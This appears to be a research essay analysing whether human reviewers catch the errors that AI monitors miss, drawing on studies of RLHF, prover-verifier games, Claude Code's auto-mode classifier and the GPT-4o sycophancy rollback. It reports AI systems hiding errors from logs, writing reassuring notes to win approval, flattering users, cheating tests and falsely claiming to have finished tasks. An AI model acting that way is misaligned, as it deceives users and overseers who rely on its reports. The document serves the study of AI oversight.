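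The models' ratings seem to depend on whether the source suits the subject, while people favored the scientist even on New Age topics. The result may not generalize, because there were only two statements of each type, but it does show that two reviewers can both be swayed by who is speaking and still believe different things.

On present evidence, the influence that people and models most clearly share is an argument for the specific answer under review. Neat formatting is probably another, since both people and reward models favoured lists in the experiments by Bharadwaj and colleagues. A confident tone has a well-documented effect on people, but its effect on models is doubtful. Flattery, vagueness and the polish of AI-written prose seem to influence models more than people, so a person reviewing a monitor's approvals has the best chance of catching mistakes where these features are present.

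### Whether larger monitors are harder to persuade

The contrast between Llama 3 8B and Gemini suggests that a company could solve much of the problem with a larger monitor. The models that Cai and colleagues tested allow a closer look, because several belong to the same family and differ mainly in size. This is the share of wrong answers that some of them rejected:

| Model | No explanation | Plain explanation | Change |
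|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion parameters | 66.7% | 27.1% | −39.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 40.6% | 17.7% | −22.9 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 43.8% | 26.0% | −17.8 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 55.4% | 38.5% | −16.9 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 46.9% | 21.9% | −25.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 40.6% | 30.2% | −10.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.7% | 13.5% | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% | −8.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% | +10.4 |
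| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% | +6.2 |

The largest Qwen and Gemma models lost the least within their families, although Gemma's losses didn't shrink steadily with size. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna caught more errors with an explanation than without one. The explanation's content made almost no difference to Gemini's results. Luna's result is less reassuring because explanations made it more lenient on a separate set of questions.

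A monitor can be hard to persuade and still perform poorly. GPT-5.4 mini lost only 4 points, but it had caught few errors to begin with, probably because it had written the wrong answers itself. GPT-5.4 with an explanation caught the same number of errors as the smallest Qwen model, but with far fewer false alarms (8% against 24%).

The researchers kept only questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly with extended thinking. Yet in the main experiment it answered 59% of them correctly, and as a judge it accepted most of the wrong answers. The amount of reasoning a monitor does before its verdict may therefore matter as much as its size.

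More capable judges also agreed more closely with experts on the literature reviews. For overall usefulness, Zhao and colleagues report that the correlation with the experts' ranking was 0.77 for GPT-5.4, 0.81 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.47 for Qwen3-235B (although the published ratings for Qwen give about 0.64). GPT-5.4's correlation was only 0.37 on whether the cited papers supported a draft's claims, the criterion closest to checking for errors.

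A monitor that closely resembles experts is useful when they are right, but it will also repeat more of their mistakes. Some evidence suggests that stronger models' errors are more like people's. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) gave logic problems to 38 models and used a psychological theory to predict which wrong conclusions people would draw. In stronger models, a larger share of the wrong answers tended to match those predictions. The correlation was modest, at 0.36, and the problems did not involve reviewing anyone's work.

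If monitors follow the same pattern, a better monitor would make the human audit look worse. Suppose a small monitor misses 30 of 100 unsafe changes and the engineer catches 20 of those 30, so 10 reach customers. A larger monitor misses only 10, but people also find those convincing, and the engineer catches 4. Her catch rate on the monitor's misses falls from 67% to 40%, even though the number of unsafe changes reaching customers falls from 10 to 6.

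## What happens when outputs are optimized for acceptance

In the two-group example, one error in five was well justified. That share depends on how a company trains its agent and which of the agent's outputs reach a reviewer. If training or selection favours outputs that reviewers approve of, well-justified errors will make up a larger share. This is the idea behind the third premise, that agents optimized for acceptance produce errors with the features reviewers respond to.

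### How selection changes the errors

Suppose an agent can't do a task correctly and keeps submitting wrong versions until the monitor accepts one. The monitor in the example misses 22% of errors. If each attempt is drawn independently from the same mix of errors, a wrong version gets through 22% of the time with one attempt, 53% with up to three and 92% with up to ten. About 64% of the accepted errors are well justified however many attempts the agent makes, but retrying sends far more well-justified errors to the human.

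Retrying does much less harm on tasks the agent can usually do. If nine in ten of its versions are correct and the monitor accepts all of those, only about 2.4% of accepted changes are wrong. Retrying is dangerous on tasks where the agent is unlikely to produce a correct version, which is a good reason to limit attempts. Claude Code's auto mode does this by returning approvals to the user after three blocks in a row. In practice, retries also depend on earlier attempts. An agent that learns why the monitor rejected the invoice change might restore the permission check, or it might only rewrite the note.

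Choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts does change the mix of plain and well-justified errors. If every draft is wrong and the monitor always scores a well-justified error above a plain one, the company gets a plain error only when all the drafts are plain. With $n$ drafts, the chosen error is well justified with probability $1 - 0.8^n$, which is 20% for one draft, 79% for seven and 89% for ten. Real scores would overlap, so the shift would be slower. When some drafts are correct, the outcome depends on whether the monitor scores them above the well-justified errors. In the earlier calculation, the monitor scored the unsafe invoice change half a point above the safe one because of the reassuring note.

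Retrying and choosing among drafts only filter what the agent already writes, whereas training changes what it writes. RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model writes output $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty, then the best possible result of training is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau}.$$

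If two errors are equally bad but one has a note that adds $\beta$ to its score, training multiplies the odds of that error relative to the other by $e^{\beta/\tau}$. With $\beta = 1.5$ and $\tau = 0.5$, that factor is about 20, so errors with such notes would go from 20% of the total to 83%. A small bias can have the same effect if the penalty is weak. The largest single-feature effect that Sharma and colleagues found in Anthropic's data, a $\beta$ of about 0.24, would produce the same shift at $\tau = 0.08$. Developers stop training well before this theoretical optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the shift more reliably than its size.

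### The same reviewers with harder errors

Suppose optimization reverses the mix, so that 20% of errors are plain and 80% are well justified. The monitor still misses 10% of the plain errors and 70% of the well-justified ones, and the human still misses 20% and 80%. Out of 1,000 errors:

| Kind of error | Errors | Monitor misses | Human then catches | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 200 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
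| Well justified | 800 | 560 | 112 | 448 |
| All | 1,000 | 580 | 128 | 452 |

The monitor now misses 58% of errors, up from 22%, and 45.2% of errors get past both reviewers, up from 12.8%. The human catches 22% of the errors the monitor misses, down from 42%, although neither reviewer has changed.

The catch rate drops because the human, working alone, would now catch only 32% of all errors, down from 68%. The two reviewers' misses don't become more strongly correlated. The covariance in the joint-miss formula is 5.8 percentage points for both mixes, and the correlation falls slightly, from 0.30 to 0.25, so a company that tracked only the correlation would get no warning of the drop.

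The catch rate also doesn't show whether optimizing for acceptance did any harm, which depends on whether it made the agent more accurate or only made its errors harder to see. Training might eliminate most of the plain errors, leaving 50 of them alongside the original 200 well-justified ones. The 20–80 mix and 22% catch rate would be the same as in the table, but only 113 errors would get past both reviewers, down from 128 before training. In the table, training instead turns plain errors into well-justified ones without reducing the total, and 452 get through. With this mix, the company is better off than before only if the total falls below about 283.

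### Training that raised approval but not accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. The researchers started with small models (7 billion parameters) that had learned to imitate good examples, then trained them further with RLHF.

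The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task, a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about reading questions and a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests supplied with each problem. They based this on a pilot study in which people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The substitute's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

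The 35 reviewers for the reading task, hired through a freelancing site, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. The ten for programming were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Nobody knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF. This is the share of wrong outputs that they approved:

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
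|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be due to the model failing on different questions. Overall approval rose by 6.0 points with the task-specific reward model, 9.4 with the general one and 14.3 in programming, while correctness barely improved.

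Reviewers spent slightly longer on each program after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. But wrong programs from the trained model could pass all the tests a reviewer wrote, whereas wrong programs from the earlier model typically failed the first test. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the errors reviewers tended to look for first. The programming result therefore doesn't depend on a persuasive note.

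As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct outputs. Accuracy improved, and the remaining errors misled reviewers far less often. This points to the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, as the cause.

### Missing stories in the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on these results and found problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), a post for ICLR Blogposts. In the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the argument they were scoring, but not the story. The training code also cut each story off after 482 tokens (word fragments), when the average story had about 5,000. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to settle the question.

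The agent usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

They then fixed the version with the general reward model by switching to a newer model, Llama 3.1, giving both it and the reward model the full story, and having the agent reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

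Restoring the original story problems while keeping the other changes isolated the effect of the missing text. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story was evidently essential for the improvement. But the original drop in accuracy as the reward rose didn't return, so the missing text alone can't explain it. The choice of model or the added reasoning must also matter.

The repaired model still answers 28% of questions wrongly. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so it's unclear whether those answers are more or less convincing than its earlier mistakes. They also didn't retrain a model with the task-specific reward model or on the programming task. They found that the programming setup cut off around a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the model towards dense code that is hard to review.

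The original researchers replied that they had limited the information by design, because people who evaluate AI outputs often can't check everything and human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues object that the researchers never mentioned these restrictions in the paper, and that the judges in the earlier research had other information to rely on. They question how much the incentive to mislead shows up in ordinary RLHF, which the researchers had claimed to study, but don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates that incentive.

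The critique seriously weakens the reading results as evidence about ordinary RLHF, because a developer would normally let the model read the story. The programming results are stronger evidence, although nobody has tested how much the length limits contributed to them.

However, the two sets of results are compatible. If a reward is the sum of quality and an acceptance cue, $q + \beta c$, an agent can raise it by improving either. An agent that has read only the first tenth of a story can rarely improve $q$, and a reward model that has read none of it can rarely detect the improvement, so the agent's main way to raise the reward is to be more persuasive, which increases $c$. Once both could read the full story, the agent earned more reward by being right. The control experiment by Wen and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, since rewarding actual correctness produced fewer misleading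 errors.

The monitor's access to information therefore matters as much as its training. A monitor that reads only the changed lines of the invoice code can't tell whether the shared helper checks permissions. If a company trains an agent on that monitor's verdicts, a reassuring note earns the agent the same reward as a real check. If the monitor can also read the helper's code, the agent has more to gain from getting the permission check right.

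### What reviewers don't see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In its model, people compare two examples of an agent's work after seeing only part of what happened. Let $G$ be the true value of what the agent did and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value a person would expect from what they saw. With enough comparisons, RLHF learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ and trains the agent to maximize it.

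The person may overrate the work or underrate it. The sizes of the two errors are

$$E^+ = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\, G - G_{\text{obs}}),$$

so $G_{\text{obs}} - G = E^+ - E^-$.

If the agent that looks best to people and the agent that is truly best each fall short by the other's standard, the first has a higher average $G_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower average $G$, so its average $G_{\text{obs}} - G$ must be higher than the second agent's. That can happen only if people overrate the first agent more, underrate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the greater overrating deceptive inflation. They call the reduced underrating overjustification, because the agent sacrifices some real value to make its good work visible. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the person, but it doesn't restrict what the person believes about the parts they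 can't see.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages from the log the user reads. If the log doesn't mention one of the programs, either the agent skipped that program or the installation failed and the agent hid the errors. A user who thinks the agent probably skipped it will prefer that log to one that shows a failure, and their feedback will teach the agent to hide errors. A user who is suspicious enough removes that incentive. In simulations, the agent's behaviour changed at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

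Suspicion also causes problems. In a second example, a successful installation normally produces no message. A user who suspects that silence means the agent did nothing will teach it to produce long logs that the user would rather not read. In the invoice case, the equivalent would be an agent that writes ten pages to prove that a simple, correct change is safe.

The theorem doesn't give the size of either effect, and the experiments used simulated people. The model also leaves out anything the agent says about its own work, such as the reassuring note. A note would give the agent another way to raise $G_{\text{obs}}$ without raising $G$, which suggests that the theory understates the problem for agents that explain themselves.

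Lang and colleagues also gave the learning algorithm information about what the person could and couldn't see. In three of four tests, the agent learned the best behaviour, which it hadn't done with ordinary RLHF. In the fourth, it still hid errors, because the feedback was consistent with more than one idea of what the person wanted.

This result gives one reason why human reviewers and AI monitors can miss the same problems even if their minds work differently. Even a careful expert will overrate the same work as the people whose feedback trained the agent if the expert reads the same log and makes similar assumptions about what is missing from it.

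### Solutions written for a small verifier

Training an agent to convince a monitor can also make its work easier for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a large OpenAI model, the prover, write solutions to grade-school maths problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, predict whether each was correct. The verifier learned from known answers, so its weaknesses didn't come from human approval.

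In its helpful role, the prover earned the most for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its sneaky role, for wrong solutions that did. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on data that included solutions from earlier rounds, then trained the prover against it.

At first, the wrong solutions that passed the verifier often contained several obvious mistakes and steps that didn't follow from one another, and a person would have caught many of them easily. Later verifiers were trained on such examples, and the wrong solutions that still passed were mostly sound but contained a subtler flaw. People became less accurate at judging them from round to round.

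This looks much like the selection process described above, but the human evidence is limited to a pilot study with ten people, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Fatigue or practice could have affected the results, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed. Participants still judged a comparatively high share of the sneaky solutions correctly.

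The main study was much larger, with 75 participants and 15,983 judgements. Participants had up to 45 seconds for each judgement and saw the solutions in random order. The study covered only the helpful solutions and two comparisons. Over the rounds, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, these solutions were about as easy to check as those the prover had written before training, and more of them were correct.

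A prover trained only to get the right answer was more accurate than the helpful prover, but its solutions grew long and eventually became largely unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. Rewarding correctness alone therefore doesn't guarantee work that people can check. The helpful prover's solutions were easier to audit because they had to be both correct and convincing to a much weaker reader.

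Kirchner and colleagues also trained provers on the verifier's score alone, the paper's most direct test of optimizing for acceptance. With enough training against a weak verifier, fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were correct, even though the verifier's scores for them rose. People's accuracy in judging these solutions didn't change significantly over three rounds, but this result comes from the same flawed pilot. So a prover can learn to get wrong answers accepted by a monitor without any clear effect on how well people judge the errors.

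The experiment complicates the third premise. Errors optimized against a weak monitor can be immediately obvious to people, which makes a human audit very useful. As the monitor improves, the errors that still get past it are more likely to be hard for people to spot too. Training a monitor on verified labels doesn't prevent this, because some errors are hard for anyone to see.

The maths problems were for schoolchildren, and the time limits were strict. The verifier also had to be the right size. One with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, while one as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. In both cases the prover's solutions were hard for people to follow.

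### A ChatGPT update that users liked

Chandna and colleagues distinguish between feedback from paid annotators, which standard RLHF uses, and feedback from a product's users. They accept that user feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in real products. One likely example is the update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

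OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company didn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

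Automated evaluations before the release generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who tested it by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in its tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model because of the positive user results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

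OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong, and on Monday it began rolling the update back. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI used user approval as part of both training and testing this model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had warned in 2019 against a similar arrangement that used hired labelers instead of users. If users tend to prefer agreement, a trial that measures what they like will count sycophancy as an improvement. The expert testers judged the model against OpenAI's intentions for it and noticed something that the trial had missed.

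In that sense, a human audit partly caught the problem and the company overruled it. This counts against the idea that people will approve whatever a system optimized for approval produces, but it is only one case, and vague unease is easier to recall once a launch has gone wrong. OpenAI also doesn't say how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out fine, so their false-alarm rate can't be estimated. The company has since committed to blocking launches because of such concerns, even when user trials look good.

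Users apparently liked the model in the trial, but their feedback after the launch helped reveal the problem. Perhaps people can approve of each flattering reply and object only when they notice the pattern. An auditor who reads outputs one at a time could miss the pattern for the same reason.

### Errors in research done by AI agents

The most far-reaching version of the third premise concerns alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. One proposal is to have AI agents do more and more of this research as they improve. Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety assessments, even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything.

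Bowkis and colleagues consider tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge with systematic errors. One example is judging how much a model's results on an honesty test reveal about its behaviour after release. They argue that an agent trained on human feedback for such tasks learns to produce work that looks correct to people, so its remaining errors will tend to be the ones people don't spot. Human researchers want approval too, but they think training optimizes agents for it more strongly.

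They give other reasons reviewers might miss an agent's errors. Agents may make mistakes that no human researcher would, and reviewers may not think to look for them. Agents may also produce more work than anyone can read carefully. Neither problem depends on optimization for acceptance, so evidence that people miss errors in AI research wouldn't by itself confirm the third premise.

The paper doesn't measure how errors are distributed, but it cites developers' evaluations on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Like the shortened stories, these tasks had no correct answer. The figures measure how often the models tried to pass off a failure as a success, not how often a reviewer would have believed them. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors of this kind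 are relatively easy to catch.

In most fields, people can also fix mistakes that reviewers miss. If the invoice change goes live, a customer will probably see someone else's invoice and complain, and the company can fix the code and add the missing test. Bowkis and colleagues agree that such feedback usually corrects mistakes over time, but they think alignment research is different because an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the error.

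In one of their proposed experiments, a team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team looks for them with AI help. Recording which kinds of error escape detection would show what reviewers miss when an agent tries to fool them. To test the third premise, the experiment would also need errors that arise from ordinary training on approval, since deliberately planted ones may be easier or harder to find.

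## How many of a monitor's misses people catch

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic ran an experiment that comes close to testing the argument's conclusion. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. The auto mode classifier judged the same commands.

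The testers blocked 143 commands and the classifier blocked 937. The classifier alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked 6. The other cells of this table follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic does not report the rates below, which are calculated from these counts. Testers caught 6 of the classifier's 116 misses, or 5.2%, compared with 14.6% of the commands the classifier blocked. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Having a tester review the commands the classifier allowed would have reduced the share of dangerous commands getting through from 11.0% to 10.4%.

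Most of that failure comes from the testers' low catch rate overall. They caught only 13.6% of all the commands, so they would have missed about 86% of the classifier's misses even if their errors had been independent. The covariance term in the catch-rate formula lowers the catch rate by another 8 points. The correlation between the two sets of misses ($\varphi$) is small, about 0.09, but the testers approved so many commands that it would have reached only 0.14 if they had approved every command the classifier missed.

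With only six catches, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, even if every session counts as a separate trial. The uncertainty is greater if the vendor reused commands, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands there were. If there were ten, for example, most of the 116 misses could come from a single command that both the classifier and most people failed to recognize as dangerous.

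Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers rejected harmless commands at a similar rate, catching 5.2% of the classifier's misses was barely better than rejecting prompts at random.

### Inattention is the likelier cause

The result fits the conclusion that human audits catch few of a monitor's misses, but it provides little evidence about whether justifications are the cause. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. A command doesn't become more persuasive because it comes after 50 others, so the testers probably blocked fewer because they had stopped reading.

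Fatigue can't fully explain the misses, since testers missed about 83% of the commands even early on. They worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad command couldn't damage anything they cared about. Some may not have understood the command. Knowing they were being evaluated should, if anything, have made them more careful.

Real users also seem keen to avoid these prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set rules that let almost any command run without asking them. These users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with the 3% of single prompts. That is some evidence that people engage when they have something worth reading, though a user may reject a sound plan because they want something else, and most single prompts are for harmless commands. Neither figure measures how many errors people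 catch.

The experiment couldn't have shown that the same justification fooled both the classifier and the testers, because the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations. Anthropic doesn't say whether the testers saw any. Any overlap in their misses more likely came from commands that didn't look dangerous to either.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and had a view of the answer before it published. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying a month earlier that auto mode was far safer than "the average human reviewer" for the main risks. The counts may well be right, but if the test commands resembled the kinds of action listed in the classifier's prompt, 89% would overstate how well the classifier does on other commands.

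Anthropic's figures from real use may undercount the harm that auto mode let through. Among sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and it may miss the same kinds of harm as auto mode's classifier.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, has already created a harder set of test cases by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Showing people the attacks it still missed would test a human audit better than showing them clearly dangerous commands.

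### People who were trying to find the answer

Other datasets pair human and model verdicts on tasks where people had more reason to pay attention. The largest is from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which collected judgments from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items. The items included agents' plans that might be unsafe, transcripts that might contain lies or sabotage, and factual questions. The human verdict was the most common answer among three raters. People were right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%, but people were right on only 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong.

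The best evidence for code comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 1,000 bugs from the history of open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the code was merged, and people found the other half only later. The best AI reviewer, running on Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the first half and 64.2% of the second in its top five comments. Human reviewers had therefore caught about 102 of the 281 bugs that the AI missed, or 36%, compared with 55% of the bugs it found.

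The 36% depends on the even split between caught and uncaught bugs, which the researchers chose, so it isn't a real-world catch rate. With the same detection rates but a different split, human reviewers who caught 30% of all bugs would catch about 20% of the AI's misses, and reviewers who caught 70% would catch about 57%. These estimates are probably too high, because the dataset can't include bugs that nobody has ever noticed, all of which human reviewers missed.

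A smaller comparison gave a different result. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compares the majority verdict of 48 experts with that of two fine-tuned models on 89 management research pitches. The experts were right on 13 of the 33 pitches the models got wrong (39%) and 24 of the 56 the models got right (43%), which is close to what we would expect if the experts' errors were independent of the models' errors.

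Here are the four comparisons together. All the percentages except the 36.7% are calculated from published figures:

| What people and models judged | People right where the model was wrong | People right where the model was right |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands | 5.2% | 14.6% |
| Bugs in code | 36% | 55% |
| Safety-related questions | 36.7% | 76% |
| Research pitches | 39% | 43% |

People did worse on the model's errors every time, by about 3 to 40 points. That gap could come from difficulty alone, as it did for the coins and the radar programs. The last two rows also measure something slightly different from an audit. Their errors include good items that the model judged to be bad. Also, on questions with several possible answers, a person who chose a different wrong answer would still have disagreed with the model, which might have been enough to prompt a second look.

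In the bug study, some of the AI reviewers missed bugs because they accepted misleading code comments or descriptions of the change, much as a monitor might accept the note on the invoice change. Yang, He and colleagues don't report whether the human reviewers missed those bugs for the same reason.

### A person still adds more than a second model

People and models make some of the same errors, but models' errors overlap more with each other. In the data from Shi and colleagues, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. The difference was larger in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), where people and four models tried to detect synthetic images presented as legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation between people's correctness and any one model's was 0.26 to 0.34, while the correlation between models was 0.66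 to 0.84.

Telling a model to think differently from people doesn't seem to reduce the overlap in their errors much. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and model errors were positively correlated in forecasting. The researchers asked the model to correct for human errors, argue against the prevailing view or use different information, but the errors stayed positively correlated in all but one case.

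People who know what the work is for can also catch many problems that an AI reviewer misses. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. In 109 of the 139 cases (78%) where a person and an AI had both reviewed the same AI-written file, the person raised a concern that the AI had missed. Nearly a quarter of human comments were about something missing from the file, compared with about 5% of AI comments.

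This is encouraging for the invoice change, whose fault is a missing check, and it complicates the earlier finding that people often overlook omissions. A maintainer who will have to live with the file probably knows better what should be in it than a hired participant reading an unfamiliar argument. However, the 78% is how often a person added something, and it leaves out whatever both reviewers overlooked, so it isn't the share of the AI's misses that people caught. Many of the concerns were about whether a rule was warranted, which is harder to verify than a bug.

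### When people see the model's answers first

Shi and colleagues also tested people who had help from a model. In one version, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale and no sign of which one Sonnet preferred. The raters' overall accuracy barely changed (61.7%, against 62.5% without help), but their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong on its own fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

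If the results are treated as an audit of Sonnet, the share of errors caught fell by 16 points, while the false alarm rate fell by only 7, from about 24% to 16%. The gap between the two rates shrank from 13 points to 4. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, ChatGPT's explanations had widened that gap. A second kind of help, in which Gemini split the task into smaller questions and answered most of them, had a similar but milder effect.

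When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong and another candidate was right, people mostly made the same mistake as Sonnet, even though they couldn't see its ranking. Among people who picked one of the candidates, only 11% chose correctly on a set of questions about lying, and 16% on a set about which of two replies a user preferred. Picking at random would have found the right one at least a third of the time.

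That is about as close as the available data come to showing people and a model accepting the same wrong answer for the same reasons, but it isn't conclusive. Sonnet may have written a better rationale for the answer it preferred, in which case the text persuaded people. Or the question may have been misleading, and people would have got it wrong anyway.

The comparison with unassisted raters has weaknesses too. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random. On two of the eight datasets, the version of Sonnet helping people couldn't search the web, while the version used for comparison could, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect worse help.

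The effect also appeared on a task much like monitoring. When people judged detailed plans for unsafe actions, they recognized 89.7% as unsafe without help and 81.2% after seeing Sonnet's candidates, but they became more accurate on safe plans.

### Finding shared errors with trusted labels

Without known answers, a company can't tell whether two reviewers agree because an output is good or because both have the same weakness. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, show how serious this problem can be when reviewers check existing labels. In their model, a reviewer supports a correct label with probability $\sigma(w)$, where $w$ is the reviewer's reliability. If a shared bias favours a wrong label with strength $d$, the reviewer supports that label with probability $\sigma(-w+d)$.

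When $d = 2w$, the two probabilities are equal. With $w = 1$ and $d = 2$, reviewers support a correct label and a wrong label favoured by the bias equally often, 73% of the time. Suppose seven out of ten reviewers support a label that had an even chance of being right. Someone who assumes the reviews are independent will be 98% sure it is correct. If the label is wrong and the bias favours it, someone who knows that the bias is present in 30% of cases will settle at about 70% confidence that it is correct, no matter how many more reviews of the same kind they collect.

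A company can detect the problem by using trusted labels to compare how often reviewers support right and wrong answers. On LLMBar, an adversarial set of AI judging tasks, later judgments supported correct initial choices 68.8% of the time and incorrect ones 68.5%, so their support was almost no evidence that a choice was correct. On another set, the gap was 17 points, so a second opinion provided some evidence.

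JABER uses such comparisons to decide when to stop asking similar reviewers. In one test, reviewers checked the false claim that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. The researchers had supplied a background note that wrongly gave the date as 22 September, and two successive model checks accepted the claim. The system had used 16 claims with known answers to estimate how much such notes could sway its reviewers, and it put the chance that they were right at only 76%. It then sent the claim to a third model, which looked up the evidence without seeing the note and answered correctly. The system made no errors on 40 test claims, though a version that assumed independent reviews made only one. All the reviewers in that test were language models, so it illustrates the method but doesn't measure how often people and monitors are misled together.

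The trusted labels don't have to be perfect. When Hossain and colleagues randomly changed up to 10% of their reference answers, the estimated correlation between AI judges' errors rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. Systematic mistakes are a much bigger problem, which planted faults avoid, because errors that also fool the labelers are recorded as correct answers.

A small set of examples can also give a poor estimate. In another experiment, Yang, Liwang and colleagues used 20 examples to estimate how often a replacement label would be right. Their estimate was 72.7%, compared with 80% on the test cases, and as a result the system didn't answer any of the cases. Measuring a human catch rate takes far more examples, because only the monitor's misses count. If the catch rate is around 40%, estimating it to within 10 points takes about 90 misses. A monitor that misses 11% of errors would have to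 be tested on more than 800 known errors to produce that many.

### A test of the whole argument

None of these studies both varies the justification and records which errors the monitor and the person each accept. A study that did both could start with several hundred different faulty code changes like the invoice change, each shown with and without the agent's note, and a similar number of correct changes to measure false alarms. Researchers should plant some of the faults and take others from an agent trained on approval.

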